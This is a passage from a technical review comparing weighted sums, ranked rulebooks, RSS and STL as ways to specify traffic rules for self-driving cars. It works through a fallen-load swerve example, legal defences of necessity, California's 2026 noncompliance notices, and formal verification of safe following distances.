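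Zero collisions in 300 episodes is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.3%. The minimum distance is only as reliable as the predictions, and about a tenth of the hybrid's steps came from a simpler backup controller. The optimization gives every predicted behaviour equal weight, however unlikely it is, and ignores any behaviour missing from the list. Choosing which predictions to include therefore implicitly sets a probability threshold.

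### Repairing rules that can't all hold

Hard rules can leave the car with no permitted trajectory. When this happens, Manas and Paschke's planner drops the soft rules and tries again, and if that fails, it uses an emergency manoeuvre. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, relax the hard rules, each up to a fixed limit. For example, a minimum distance of 2 metres might shrink to 1 metre but no further.

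Wu and Lyu's planner estimates the collision risk to every other road user and looks for trajectories where nobody's risk can fall without someone else's rising. In one simulation, a car is approaching a junction, with an ambulance close behind, when a hidden pedestrian steps out. Braking hard leads to a collision with the ambulance. A planner that minimizes the total relaxation of the rules brakes gently and nearly hits the pedestrian. Wu and Lyu's planner steers the car out of its lane and passes the pedestrian safely.

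Wu and Lyu's method ranks people above lane keeping, as most rulebooks would, although they present it as needing no weights or priorities. Its only objectives are risks to road users, and the lane rule is a limit that the planner may relax.

The planner doesn't rank road users. It chooses the candidate closest to its original steering and acceleration, so if one candidate endangers the pedestrian and another endangers the ambulance crew, it picks whichever needs the smaller change. Ease of steering isn't a good reason to put one person at risk instead of another, even if the rule is impartial in a sense. The risk estimates are also coarse. The planner uses ten sampled futures, so each person's estimated risk comes in steps of 10%, and a 3% risk will usually appear as zero.

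When the original rules can be met, Wu and Lyu check the plan against further samples. If 59 new samples all comply, they can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation is at most 5%, provided the samples represent real behaviour. A limit of one in a million would require about 3 million samples. The limit in a specification can easily be much stricter than the planner can check while driving.

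Repair is also slow. It took an average of 2.7 seconds at the junction and 44.8 seconds in a motorway emergency with more road users, so Wu and Lyu computed the manoeuvres before running the simulation.

### Scoring driving agents with ranked rules

Priorities can also help testers identify which failures matter most. The 19 rules in ScenicRules, the benchmark from Chang and colleagues, cover collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side, time to collision, reactions to pedestrians and cyclists, clearance, speed, lane position, progress and comfort. Testers might rank progress first for an ambulance, predictable behaviour higher in dense traffic, or extra distance higher for a car with weak brakes.

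Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving agents in simulation, one that followed a planned path by fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, with 30 variations of each. In one scenario, the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one run, the car collides and also breaks the clearance and time-to-collision rules. In another, it avoids the collision by swerving off the road, which also breaks the rules on lane keeping and on driving on the correct side. Both runs break three rules, so counting violations can't separate them, but a rulebook with collisions at the top ranks the swerve as better.

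The benchmark summarizes the results by giving each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, so each rule outweighs all the lower ones combined. Chang and colleagues then add the weights of the broken rules and divide by the total for breaking every rule, which gives an error between 0 and 1.

In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based agent broke at least one rule in 77% of runs, compared with 97% for the trained agent. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke a rule in more than 96% of runs, but the rule-based agent's average error was 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the trained agent. Breaking a comfort rule is enough to count as a failure, so these percentages aren't crash rates. Averaging the errors lets good runs offset bad ones, as in NAVSIM.

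### What people choose

Researchers can test whether a rulebook's ranking matches human judgement by asking people to compare trajectories. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues built 92 scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, and asked annotators which of two they preferred. Chang and colleagues used these judgements to test their own rulebook, which puts collisions first, followed by road compliance, clearance and similar safety rules, predictable behaviour, and precautions such as time to collision.

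| Model | Agreement with the annotators' overall preference |
|---|---|
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| The same with tuned parameters, such as clearance distances | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a strict ranking captures much of what the annotators preferred. The untuned rulebook was also designed without using these judgements, whereas the last three models learned from them. But logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, has an agreement rate within two percentage points of the ranking's, so the data don't show that people reason by strict priority instead of weighing one thing against another.

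The median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's disagreement to this variation between people. That is plausible, but a model could exceed 84%, because combining many judgements can cancel out individual differences.

Chang and colleagues raised agreement to 86% by keeping collisions at the top and choosing the best order of the other rule groups for each scenario. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context. In one scenario, the default rulebook makes the car swerve to give nearby pedestrians more room. Most annotators wanted it to keep its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. This suggests that people consider responsibility as well as distance.

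However, some of the gain may come from fitting the data. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and the researchers seem to have used the same judgements to choose the order for each scenario and to score it. Even with that advantage, the rankings did not match 14% of the comparisons. This could be due to differences between people or to trade-offs that no strict ranking of these groups can express.

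The definitions of the rules also matter. Chang and colleagues changed the rulebook to classify other vehicles as in front or to the side based on the direction the car is facing instead of its planned path. This changed the preferred trajectory in only 23 comparisons but the deciding rule in 251, so in at least 228 comparisons a different rule led to the same choice. Agreement with people's choices is therefore weak evidence that a rulebook has the right priorities.

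The largest gap in the evidence concerns the objection to strict priority. Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the comparison because of limitations in the dataset, and argue that including these lowest-ranked rules couldn't have made the results worse. But strict priority sacrifices the lowest-ranked rules most. Someone might rank clearance above delay in every ordinary case and still refuse a five-minute detour for one centimetre of extra clearance, and this study couldn't detect that preference.

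A direct test would offer people a small, fixed gain on a higher rule and increase the loss on a lower one until they rejected the trade. Someone with strict priorities would never reject it, but for everyone else, the loss at which they did would give an estimate of the exchange rate or tolerance that a planner needs.

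## Crossing a line to avoid a crash

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) detects a fallen load 18 metres ahead. A solid line separates its lane from oncoming traffic. The car travels 4.5 metres during its 0.3-second reaction time, then brakes at 7 m/s². It hits the load at √(15² − 2 × 7 × 13.5) = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

The car could swerve instead. At a steady 15 m/s, it covers the remaining 13.5 metres in 0.9 seconds. It can miss the load by moving 2 metres sideways in that time, which requires a sideways acceleration of 2 × 2 / 0.9², or about 4.9 m/s². This swerve would be violent but possible on a dry road.

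These sums assume that the car is a point, reaches full braking or steering instantly, and has exact positions for everything around it. They also stop at the load, where the car is still moving sideways at 4.4 m/s. If it then steers back equally hard, it gets 4 metres from its original path before it starts to return, and it is back on that path 3.9 seconds after first detecting the load. In that time, it and an oncoming car at the same speed would close a gap of 117 metres, so the swerve needs about 120 metres of empty lane unless the other driver brakes.

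The weighted sum here uses three penalties. The crash penalty is proportional to the kinetic energy lost, with 100 points for the energy the car has at 15 m/s, so hitting the load at 6 m/s adds 16 points. Crossing the line adds 5 points, and each second of delay adds 0.1. The rulebook also scores collisions by energy, and it ranks avoiding them first, then not crossing the line, then making progress.

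### An empty lane

If the opposite lane is empty, the weighted sum favours the swerve, which has a penalty of 5 points instead of 16. But an engineer who raised the line penalty to 20 to stop needless overtaking would also make the car hit the load, because a crash at 6 m/s uses up only 16% of the car's energy. A flat penalty of 100 for any crash would avoid that mistake, but braking before an unavoidable crash would then not reduce the penalty.

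The rulebook gives the same answer without weights. Censi and colleagues give a nearly identical example, with an obstacle ahead, no time to stop and a double solid line. Their rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. They add in a caption that this assumes nobody outside the picture is in the way.

RSS also requires the swerve, since it wouldn't cause another crash and the RSS formulas don't include solid lines. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) write in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that RSS doesn't specifically address conflicts between following the traffic code and avoiding harm. That is true of the formulas, but Mobileye's summary of the model ranks one above the other.

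An STL specification that contains only "never touch an obstacle" and "never cross the line" doesn't determine which trajectory the car should take, because every available one breaks one of the two formulas. An engineer has to rank the formulas or add an exception to the second.

### An oncoming car

Now suppose another car is 40 metres away in the opposite lane, also travelling at 15 m/s. If the first car swerves and the other driver does nothing, they meet head-on 1.3 seconds after the first car saw the load. If the cars are equally heavy, the crash uses up the energy of both and carries a penalty of 200 points. Staying in the lane and braking carries a penalty of 16, so under the weighted sum the car stays in its lane.

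It does so only when a head-on crash is likely enough. If the planner predicts that the other driver will probably pull over, and estimates the chance of a crash at p, the expected penalty for swerving is 5 + 200p. This is less than 16 whenever p is below 5.5%. The car would therefore risk a head-on crash, with a chance of up to about one in 18, to avoid denting its bonnet on a fallen load. The sum doesn't distinguish between a risk to the car's own passengers and a risk the car imposes on people who had nothing to do with the emergency.

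If the crash is certain, the simple rulebook also keeps the car in its lane, because the head-on crash has the worse collision score. In a second example, Censi and colleagues consider a car that must hit either the obstacle or an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause. The car then hits the obstacle, because it would be to blame for a crash on the wrong side of the road.

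RSS gives the same answer because it does not allow an evasive manoeuvre to endanger anyone else. The two STL formulas again don't settle the choice. "Never touch an obstacle" doesn't distinguish the load from the oncoming car, and a robustness value based on distance measures how far the car overlaps an object, not how badly anyone is hurt. The specification would need a separate formula for each kind of collision and a ranking of those formulas.

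### Whether ranking by fault reproduces RSS

Censi and colleagues claim that their second example "fully captures the concept" of RSS. Both approaches would hit the obstacle rather than the oncoming car, but the ranking works only once someone has defined fault, and the case of the load shows how much depends on that definition.

If the load fell from a lorry a moment ago, the car had no chance to keep a safe distance from it. If the load was already lying beyond a bend, the car was driving too fast for what it could see. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) instead of 15 m/s, it would have stopped just within the 18 metres. Under the RSS principle about limited visibility, hitting the load in the second case would be the car's own fault, just like hitting the oncoming car. The ranking then no longer separates the two crashes, so the choice has to be based on severity. The load, the line and the oncoming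 car are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires RSS's calculation of a safe speed, which the ranking can't provide.

The ranking also has no effect on a drive that ends without a collision. A car that follows another at 20 m/s without crashing scores zero on both collision rules, whether its gap is 5 metres or the 34 metres from Hasuo's example. RSS forbids the 5-metre gap even if no crash follows. A designer could add a rule that measures how far the gap falls short of the RSS distance, and rank it near the top. The rulebook would then contain RSS, and the added rule would be the main safeguard against following too closely.

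nuTonomy's planner provides some evidence about the narrower claim. In a test with an unavoidable collision, other vehicles moved towards the car at 1 m/s. The planner chose one path when both kinds of collision had equal rank and a different path when at-fault collisions ranked higher. So the ranking does change what a real planner chooses in a forced crash. The test says nothing about whether the car could have avoided being there.

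### Fault above severity

Ranking fault first can also lead to the worse crash. In a variant of the example, a cyclist rather than the load has just fallen into the car's path, and another car is parked beside the lane where the self-driving car would swerve. If the self-driving car brakes in its lane, it hits the cyclist at 6 m/s but is not at fault. If it swerves, it misses the cyclist but scrapes the parked car and is at fault. The fault-first rulebook makes the car hit the cyclist, and so does RSS, as in the earlier case of the child and the car alongside. Rulebooks that follow RSS more closely will produce this result in more cases.

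Ranking severity first corrects this case but causes a problem in another. Suppose a second cyclist, riding correctly, takes the place of the parked car, and the self-driving car would hit her at 5 m/s. The severity-first rulebook steers the car into her because that impact is 1 m/s slower, a difference well within the error of any prediction. D'Amato and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. They also cite the philosopher Patrick Lin, who warns that a car designed to minimize harm might aim for cyclists who wear helmets, because they are more likely to survive.

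A rulebook can avoid both results by splitting collisions by severity and by fault, in this order:

1. serious injury that is the car's fault;
2. serious injury that others cause;
3. minor damage that is the car's fault;
4. minor damage that others cause.

The car then scrapes the parked car to save the fallen cyclist, because rule 2 outranks rule 3. It doesn't hit the second cyclist to save the first, because rule 1 outranks rule 2. It brakes in its lane when faced with the load and an oncoming car. The objection to fault-first ranking therefore applies only to that ranking, and rulebooks can express a better one. But somebody has to set the threshold between serious and minor, and near that threshold a small change in predicted speed can reverse the choice.

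### How the law treats the swerve

American law partly addresses this choice for human drivers. D'Amato and colleagues set out Florida's conditions for the defence of necessity, using the state's standard jury instructions. The driver must have reasonably believed there was an emergency, which they must not have intentionally caused. The emergency must have threatened significant and imminent harm to a person, with no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. A swerve into an empty lane easily meets these conditions if the load could hurt a passenger. If the load is a bale of straw, it is less clear that the threatened harm is significant.

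A driver who leaves the lane to avoid a crash doesn't always need the defence of necessity, because the swerve may not be an offence. A Texas statute requires drivers to stay in one lane only "as nearly as practical". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that a driver may prudently leave the lane to some degree to avoid an unexpected fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. The lane rule in a self-driving car should therefore give such a swerve a violation score of zero. A higher rule has to justify the swerve only when the car breaks the lane rule out of necessity.

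The law can even require a driver to swerve. California's civil jury instructions cite a 1959 appeal case, *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*, which held that ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid the collision. Never crossing a solid line could therefore be negligent. The duty resembles the fifth principle of RSS, but a jury decides afterwards what was reasonable.

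D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into a short hierarchy. The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to help another. Subject to that, it must actively avoid harm, and subject to both, it must follow the traffic code. Their planner treats the duty of care as a minimum distance that depends on speed, road surface and the kind of road user. When it predicts a collision, it works through these options:

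1. Avoid the collision, keep the minimum distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, give up the minimum distance from the hazard itself, but still avoid the collision and obey the code.
3. If that is impossible, break the code to avoid the collision, provided that nobody else comes within the minimum distance and the car can return to compliance or reach a safe state by the end of the plan.
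4. If that is impossible, brake and steer as hard as necessary to reduce the impact, without endangering anyone else.

If the other lane is empty, the car reaches the third option and swerves. Returning to its lane takes 3.9 seconds, well within the planning horizon of about 10 seconds that D'Amato and colleagues consider typical. Planning only three seconds ahead wouldn't be enough to establish that the car would get back. If a car is coming the other way, only the fourth option remains.

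This is a strict ranking with an RSS-like limit at the top, so it combines two of the approaches compared here. It is also stricter than the law it comes from. The general requirement protects objects as well as people, so on its plain wording the car may not scrape the parked car to spare the fallen cyclist. Florida's balance of harms would very probably excuse that scrape. D'Amato and colleagues reduce the balance to whether there is a collision, however serious, and concede that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome. They accept this so that no programmer has to weigh one person's life against another's. That is a good reason not to swap a collision with the first cyclist for one with the second, but a weak reason not to hit an empty parked car instead.

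They are more convincing on self-inflicted emergencies. If a car rounded the bend too fast, the defence of necessity may no longer apply. They argue that the car should still swerve, because the earlier speeding is no reason to hurt someone now. A planner should therefore ignore whether the company would win in court. This reasoning also counts against a rulebook that ranks fault above everything else.

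### A stopped van

In the third variant, the car sees a stopped van from far enough away to brake comfortably. Nobody is in danger, and staying behind the line would only delay the car.

With the weights above, crossing the line carries the same penalty as a 50-second delay. If the planner predicts that the van will stay longer than that, the car should pass as soon as the lane is clear, and otherwise it should wait. But a planner that looks only 10 seconds ahead counts at most 1 point for delay, against 5 points for crossing the line, so it chooses to wait at every step. Without an extra term for delay beyond the planner's horizon, the car will stay behind a broken-down van indefinitely.

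The rulebook also makes the car wait indefinitely, because it ranks the rule against crossing the line above the rule to make progress. Reversing the two rules makes the car cross at once, even if the van's driver is getting back in, and would let it cross solid lines to overtake anyone slightly slower. Neither order matches how a good driver behaves. RSS permits both waiting and passing, as long as the car keeps safe distances. An STL rule against ever crossing the line makes the car wait.

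Here the missing piece is usually a legal exception. Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code, reprinted in the bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle it unless it is safe and they need to enter premises or a side road. They may also cross if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. As a formula, this becomes

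G( over_line ⇒ (safe ∧ turning_off) ∨ (necessary ∧ clear ∧ (passing_stationary ∨ passing_slow)) ).

The predicate passing_slow is true when the car is overtaking one of the three listed road users and that road user's speed is at most 4.5 m/s.

Adding this exception to the rulebook solves the problem with its rule order. A lawful pass now scores zero on the line rule, so the choice depends on progress, and the car goes round the van when the road is clear. Overtaking a slow-moving car still violates the line rule. Adding the same exception to the weighted sum would remove the 5-point penalty for a lawful pass.

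### The trouble with listing exceptions

The formula looks complete, but it fails in the middle of an ordinary manoeuvre. "Globally" checks every moment. If the van sets off while the car is beside it, passing_stationary becomes false and the car is suddenly in breach, though its driver, if it had one, would have done nothing wrong. An engineer can fix this by checking permission only when the crossing begins and requiring the car to return within T seconds:

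G( over_line ∧ P(¬over_line) ⇒ permitted ) ∧ G( over_line ⇒ F[0,T](¬over_line) ).

P again means "at the previous time step", and "permitted" stands for everything after the arrow in the first formula. The new version allows for the moving van, but it no longer requires the road to stay clear after the crossing begins, so another rule has to cover an oncoming car that appears halfway through. The Highway Code also gives no value for T.

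Its other words need definitions too. If the engineer defined "necessary" loosely, the formula could let the car drive past a whole queue at a red light, because those vehicles are stationary. *Road markings*, the UK government's guidance, gives the exception as avoiding a stationary vehicle "blocking the lane", which is narrower than passing a stationary vehicle. A van that takes up a third of the lane might qualify only under the broader wording. SAE International's *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) calls for turning such context-dependent terms into unambiguous, testable requirements. That makes the car's behaviour predictable, but each definition can be wrong in cases nobody considered.

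The most serious gap is that the rule 129 formula forbids swerving around the load even when the opposite lane is empty, because the load isn't a vehicle, a bicycle or a horse. A car that treated the formula as a hard constraint would hit the load. *Double white lines*, a 1968 trade article in Commercial Motor, reports that the regulations of the time also let drivers cross to avoid an accident or because of circumstances outside their control. The rule 129 summary omits both exceptions, which a human reader would infer from common sense but a computer wouldn't.

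Engineers could add these exceptions, and others for slow tractors, runners and loose sheep, but exceptions to one rule depend on what the other rules require. nuTonomy's engineers estimated that a whole jurisdiction would need 200 rules, which gives 19,900 pairs that might conflict, not counting conflicts among three or more rules. Most pairs, such as a parking rule and a motorway merging rule, never apply at the same time. That makes the work more manageable than the number suggests, but nobody can know in advance which pairs will apply together.

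A shorter, general exception would let the car cross if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid a collision. An STL formula can't check this condition by itself, because it describes one trajectory and the condition depends on all the trajectories the car didn't take. The planner has to search those alternatives and pass the result to the formula as an input. A monitor that checks the log afterwards would have to repeat the search. A rulebook needs no such exception because it already works by comparing the available trajectories.

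Written exceptions work well for the stopped van, where the law has a settled answer and the car has time, but the case of the load needs a ranking.

### A partly hidden lane

In the last variant, the load is back, and a bend hides everything beyond the first 60 metres of the opposite lane. The swerve needs about 120 clear metres if an oncoming driver doesn't brake, so a car hidden between 60 and 120 metres away could hit the swerving car.

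Whether the car swerves now depends on traffic. If one car a minute comes the other way at 15 m/s, the cars are 900 metres apart on average, and the chance that one is in the hidden stretch is about 6.7%. With one every two minutes, it is about 3.3%. Suppose that any car in that stretch would collide with the self-driving car if it swerved. The weighted sum favours swerving when the chance of a collision is below 5.5%, so the car swerves on the quieter road and hits the load on the busier one.

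A rulebook needs a risk measure to choose between swerving and staying in the lane. If it compares expected energy, swerving scores 200p and staying scores 16, so the car swerves whenever p is below 8%, which it is on both roads. With this measure, a strict ranking favors swerving slightly more than the weighted sum does, because crossing the line no longer counts against it. If the rulebook compares worst cases, the car stays in its lane on both roads. It also stays if at-fault collisions rank first with no risk threshold and the load fell without warning, since any chance of a head-on crash then outweighs a certain crash that isn't the car's fault.

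RSS uses an assumed speed for the hidden driver instead of a probability, and adds up the two cars' stopping distances. The first car needs 21 metres. A driver at 15 m/s who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 43, which makes 64 metres in total. The car can see only 60, so it must stay in its lane and hit the load. If regulators assumed braking at 5 m/s², the total would be 58 metres, and RSS would require the swerve. (Both totals are slightly optimistic, because tyres that are steering hard can't also brake at the full 7 m/s².)

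This supports a warning from D'Amato and colleagues. They consider RSS distances considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires, and point out that an overcautious distance can rule out an evasive manoeuvre that would have worked. But they favour caution when the lane is hidden, saying that a court may treat a lane change as negligence instead of necessity if the driver can't reasonably determine what harm it might do.

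In STL, whether the car may swerve depends on how the predicate "clear" is defined. If it means that the sensors detect no vehicle, a road hidden by the bend counts as clear, and an exception for emergencies would permit the swerve. If it means that the car can see 120 metres of empty lane, the same exception would not permit it. The second definition is much safer, but STL does not favour either one.

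### Who judges the breach

In California, a police officer may now be the first person to judge the crossing. Since 1 July 2026, officers who see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. Previously, they could ticket only human drivers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the procedure in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that the notice goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

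The officer must record the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed to put others at risk of injury. A manufacturer that passes the notice on late can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

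Nothing on that list explains why the car crossed the line. An officer who arrived after somebody had cleared the load might see no reason for the swerve in the video. The section on notices contains no procedure for arguing that the violation was necessary. But the DMV may demand camera footage and plots of the car's speed, acceleration, braking and steering commands, and distance and speed relative to objects in its path. From the distance of 18 metres and the speed of 15 m/s, an investigator could work out that braking alone would have ended in a crash at 6 m/s.

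Those records show what the car did but not which alternatives its planner rejected. A separate section of the regulations lets the DMV ask for a description of the incident, including contributing factors, along with the software version and any similar incidents. A manufacturer could answer with the rule that determined the choice, or with the scores of the two trajectories and a defence of the weights.

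A notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV says it will investigate and decide what the manufacturer must fix (The Washington Times, 2026). Repeated or severe violations may lead to gradual sanctions, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The new regulations let the DMV reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person on board. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

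In November 2026 the DMV acted on a pattern of behavior when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. It called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News did not say whether notices played any part. A court that hears a plea of necessity judges one driver on one occasion, but the DMV judges software that will make the same choice in every car that meets the same load. A badly chosen weight or priority should therefore matter far more to the DMV than a single justified swerve.

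### The four variants compared

The table uses the weights and the rulebook from the start of the section, and adds the principles from D'Amato and colleagues.

| Approach | Empty lane | Oncoming car | Stopped van | Partly hidden lane | What designers must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Swerve | Brake in lane, unless the chance of a crash is below 5.5% | Pass if the expected wait exceeds 50 s | Swerve if the chance of a crash is below 5.5% | Protection for people outside the emergency; a cost for delay beyond the planning horizon |
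| Rulebook | Swerve | Brake in lane | Wait indefinitely | Swerve below 8% on expected energy; brake in lane on the worst case | Legal exceptions, a risk measure, and an order for fault and severity |
| RSS | Swerve | Brake in lane | Wait or pass | Brake in lane if hidden drivers brake at 4 m/s²; swerve if they brake at 5 | Traffic law, progress and a ranking of harms |
| STL, two basic formulas | No trajectory complies | No trajectory complies | Wait; rule 129 would permit a pass | No trajectory is sure to comply | A ranking or exceptions, and a definition of "clear" |
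| D'Amato and colleagues | Swerve | Brake in lane | Pass if the code allows it or is open to interpretation | Brake in lane | Numbers for the duty-of-care distance |

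## What can be verified

If a self-driving car that uses RSS runs into the car in front, the RSS distance may have been the wrong requirement, or a software fault may have left a shorter gap. The car may also have kept the required gap while the front car braked harder than RSS assumes. Verification therefore has to check whether the specification expresses what its writers meant, whether the car's software meets it, and whether the model's assumptions hold on the road. A mathematical proof can show only that the software meets the specification within the model.

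### Why test mileage isn't enough

Driving on real roads tests all three at once, because a crash counts whatever caused it. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it takes far too long. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, at one in a billion. At that rate, a fleet would drive a billion hours between fatal accidents on average, or about 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, calculate that this much driving would take 1,000 people 114 years, day and night.

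A billion hours of driving without a fatality would not be enough to show that a car meets the target of one fatality per billion hours. A car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without a fatality, and a car three times as dangerous still has a 5% chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than the target, the fleet would need to drive about three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a fatality. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that testing must start again after any change to the planning software, because the new code may have introduced a new failure.

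They also reject the usual shortcuts for showing that a car is safe. Disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, are more common than crashes, but the rare difficult cases may not follow the same pattern. A car that passes a list of test scenarios may fail others. A simulator can correctly predict the crash rate of one version of the software and still be wrong about the next. For example, the new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old version never did this, the simulator could match its record perfectly even though the simulated drivers react wrongly to the odd behavior.

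The argument is convincing for a target of one death per billion hours of driving but much weaker for a modest target. To show that a car is no worse than the human rate of one death per million hours, a fleet would need to drive about three million hours without a fatality, or 300 hours for each of 10,000 cars. Nonfatal injury crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Discarding all earlier evidence after every change is also very strict, although it is hard to say how much of that evidence still applies after a given change.

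Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof for planning, but they accept testing on recorded data for perception. Recordings of the road are largely independent of what the car decides to do, so engineers can reuse them to test new perception software. With redundant sensors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider about 100,000 hours of recordings sufficient.

### A machine-checked proof of the safe distance

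The original proof of the RSS distance was written by hand, so it could contain mistakes. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) redid the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of an argument about computer decisions and continuous motion.

Their model is a loop. On each pass, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is safe, each car may have any acceleration within its limits. If it isn't, the rear car must brake at b or more. The cars then move for up to one response time, and the loop repeats. The theorem is that the rear car never passes the front car's position, for any allowed accelerations and any number of passes through the loop.

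The proof needs a condition that holds at the start and that every pass of the loop preserves. Here the condition is that if both cars braked now, the rear one at b and the front one at B, the rear car would stop behind the front car. With Hasuo's example values and both cars at 20 m/s, the rear car needs 50 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the condition requires a gap of 25 metres. The safe distance is 34.1 metres, and the extra 9.1 metres cover the worst that can happen before the controller decides again.

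Strauss and Mitsch proved a similar theorem for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. They also proved that both distances are the shortest that guarantee safety. If the cars start any closer, they can collide in the model. Making RSS less cautious therefore requires changing its assumptions or the cars' response.

The theorems don't cover sideways motion, so they leave out cut-ins and lane changes. Strauss and Mitsch explain that the lengthwise proof doesn't easily extend to sideways motion, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can change its sideways direction without stopping. The model also has only two cars, gives the controller their exact positions and speeds, and ignores tyre friction.

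### From the model to code

The model allows many choices, and a real controller has to pick one. If engineers can prove that it always picks one the model allows, the safety theorem also applies to the controller. Strauss and Mitsch proved this for a simple rule that always accelerates as hard as possible while the gap is safe. They then defined a translation into Python and proved that the translated program can reach only states the model allows. That proof doesn't account for rounding errors, which they suggest tracking with interval arithmetic. The translation handles only assignments, choices and loops, so it suits a small controller better than a whole driving system.

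For code without such a proof, Strauss and Mitsch derive a monitor from the model. It compares the measured state before and after each step and raises an alarm if the model does not allow that change. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. The faulty controller remained in use, and the rear car hit the front car.

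The same monitor can detect a broken assumption, such as the front car braking harder than B, but only once it is happening. By then the gap may be too short.

A theorem prover also can't detect that a formula describes the wrong rule. In the paper's formula for the proper response, the front car must accelerate at B or more, but in the explanation beside it, the car may brake at up to B. The printed formula is probably missing a minus sign, as is the printed monitor. A prover wouldn't catch this mistake, because the theorem is easier to prove when the front car speeds up.

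### Delays, blame and unintended permissions

Roohi and colleagues found a more serious gap when they formalized RSS in 2018. The RSS response time covers how long a car takes to react, but in the model, the car instantly knows everyone's current position and speed, whereas real sensors and computers need time to determine them. They argue informally that if cars apply the RSS distances to slightly old observations, they can follow every rule and still crash.

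An obvious remedy is to include both delays in the response time. If the car needs 0.3 seconds to observe and another 0.3 to react, the safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 34.1 to 43.5 metres. Roohi and colleagues warn that any such fix needs its own proof. The KeYmaera X proof doesn't cover it, because the controller it models always has current information.

Delays also make it harder to assign blame. RSS uses the moment when the situation became dangerous to determine who should have responded, and two cars with different delays may identify different moments. In a cut-in, each could conclude that the other had to respond. By definition, a driver who follows the rules is never to blame. This is useful only if every crash has someone to blame, which Roohi and colleagues leave as an open problem. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could express their problems, partly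 because none could handle delays.

Writing the rules formally can also reveal that they permit something nobody wanted. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, expressed part of RSS in a logic of obligations. Their first version of "right of way is given, not taken" forbade a car to proceed unless everyone else had given way. In that logic, a car that can't avoid sliding through a wet junction then has a duty to make everyone else give way. They replaced this version with a rule that a car without right of way must not proceed. They also added a duty for the group to give right of way to somebody, since otherwise nobody would move.

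Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object most strongly to the way RSS checks other vehicles one at a time. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly for no reason, the car behind it brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. The first car has kept to its proper response towards the second, and RSS doesn't make it responsible for what happens between the other two. They conclude that RSS lets a car facilitate a crash.

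The example is realistic, but the analysis leaves out the duty to avoid a crash when possible, which is the principle most likely to forbid such braking. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered that principle and the one about limited visibility too vague to formalize. The 2017 RSS paper does define an evasive manoeuvre mathematically, so the principle isn't entirely vague, but whether it covers a crash between two other cars is unclear.

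### Monitoring a plan that satisfies its formula

STL makes it easier to state a property precisely, but engineers still have to check the car against it. *A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving* (Aasi, Vasile and Belta, 2021) expresses traffic rules in STL and uses them as constraints in the planner. Its proof of correctness applies to a deterministic environment, in which everything happens as the model predicts. The planner looks one second ahead and assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading.

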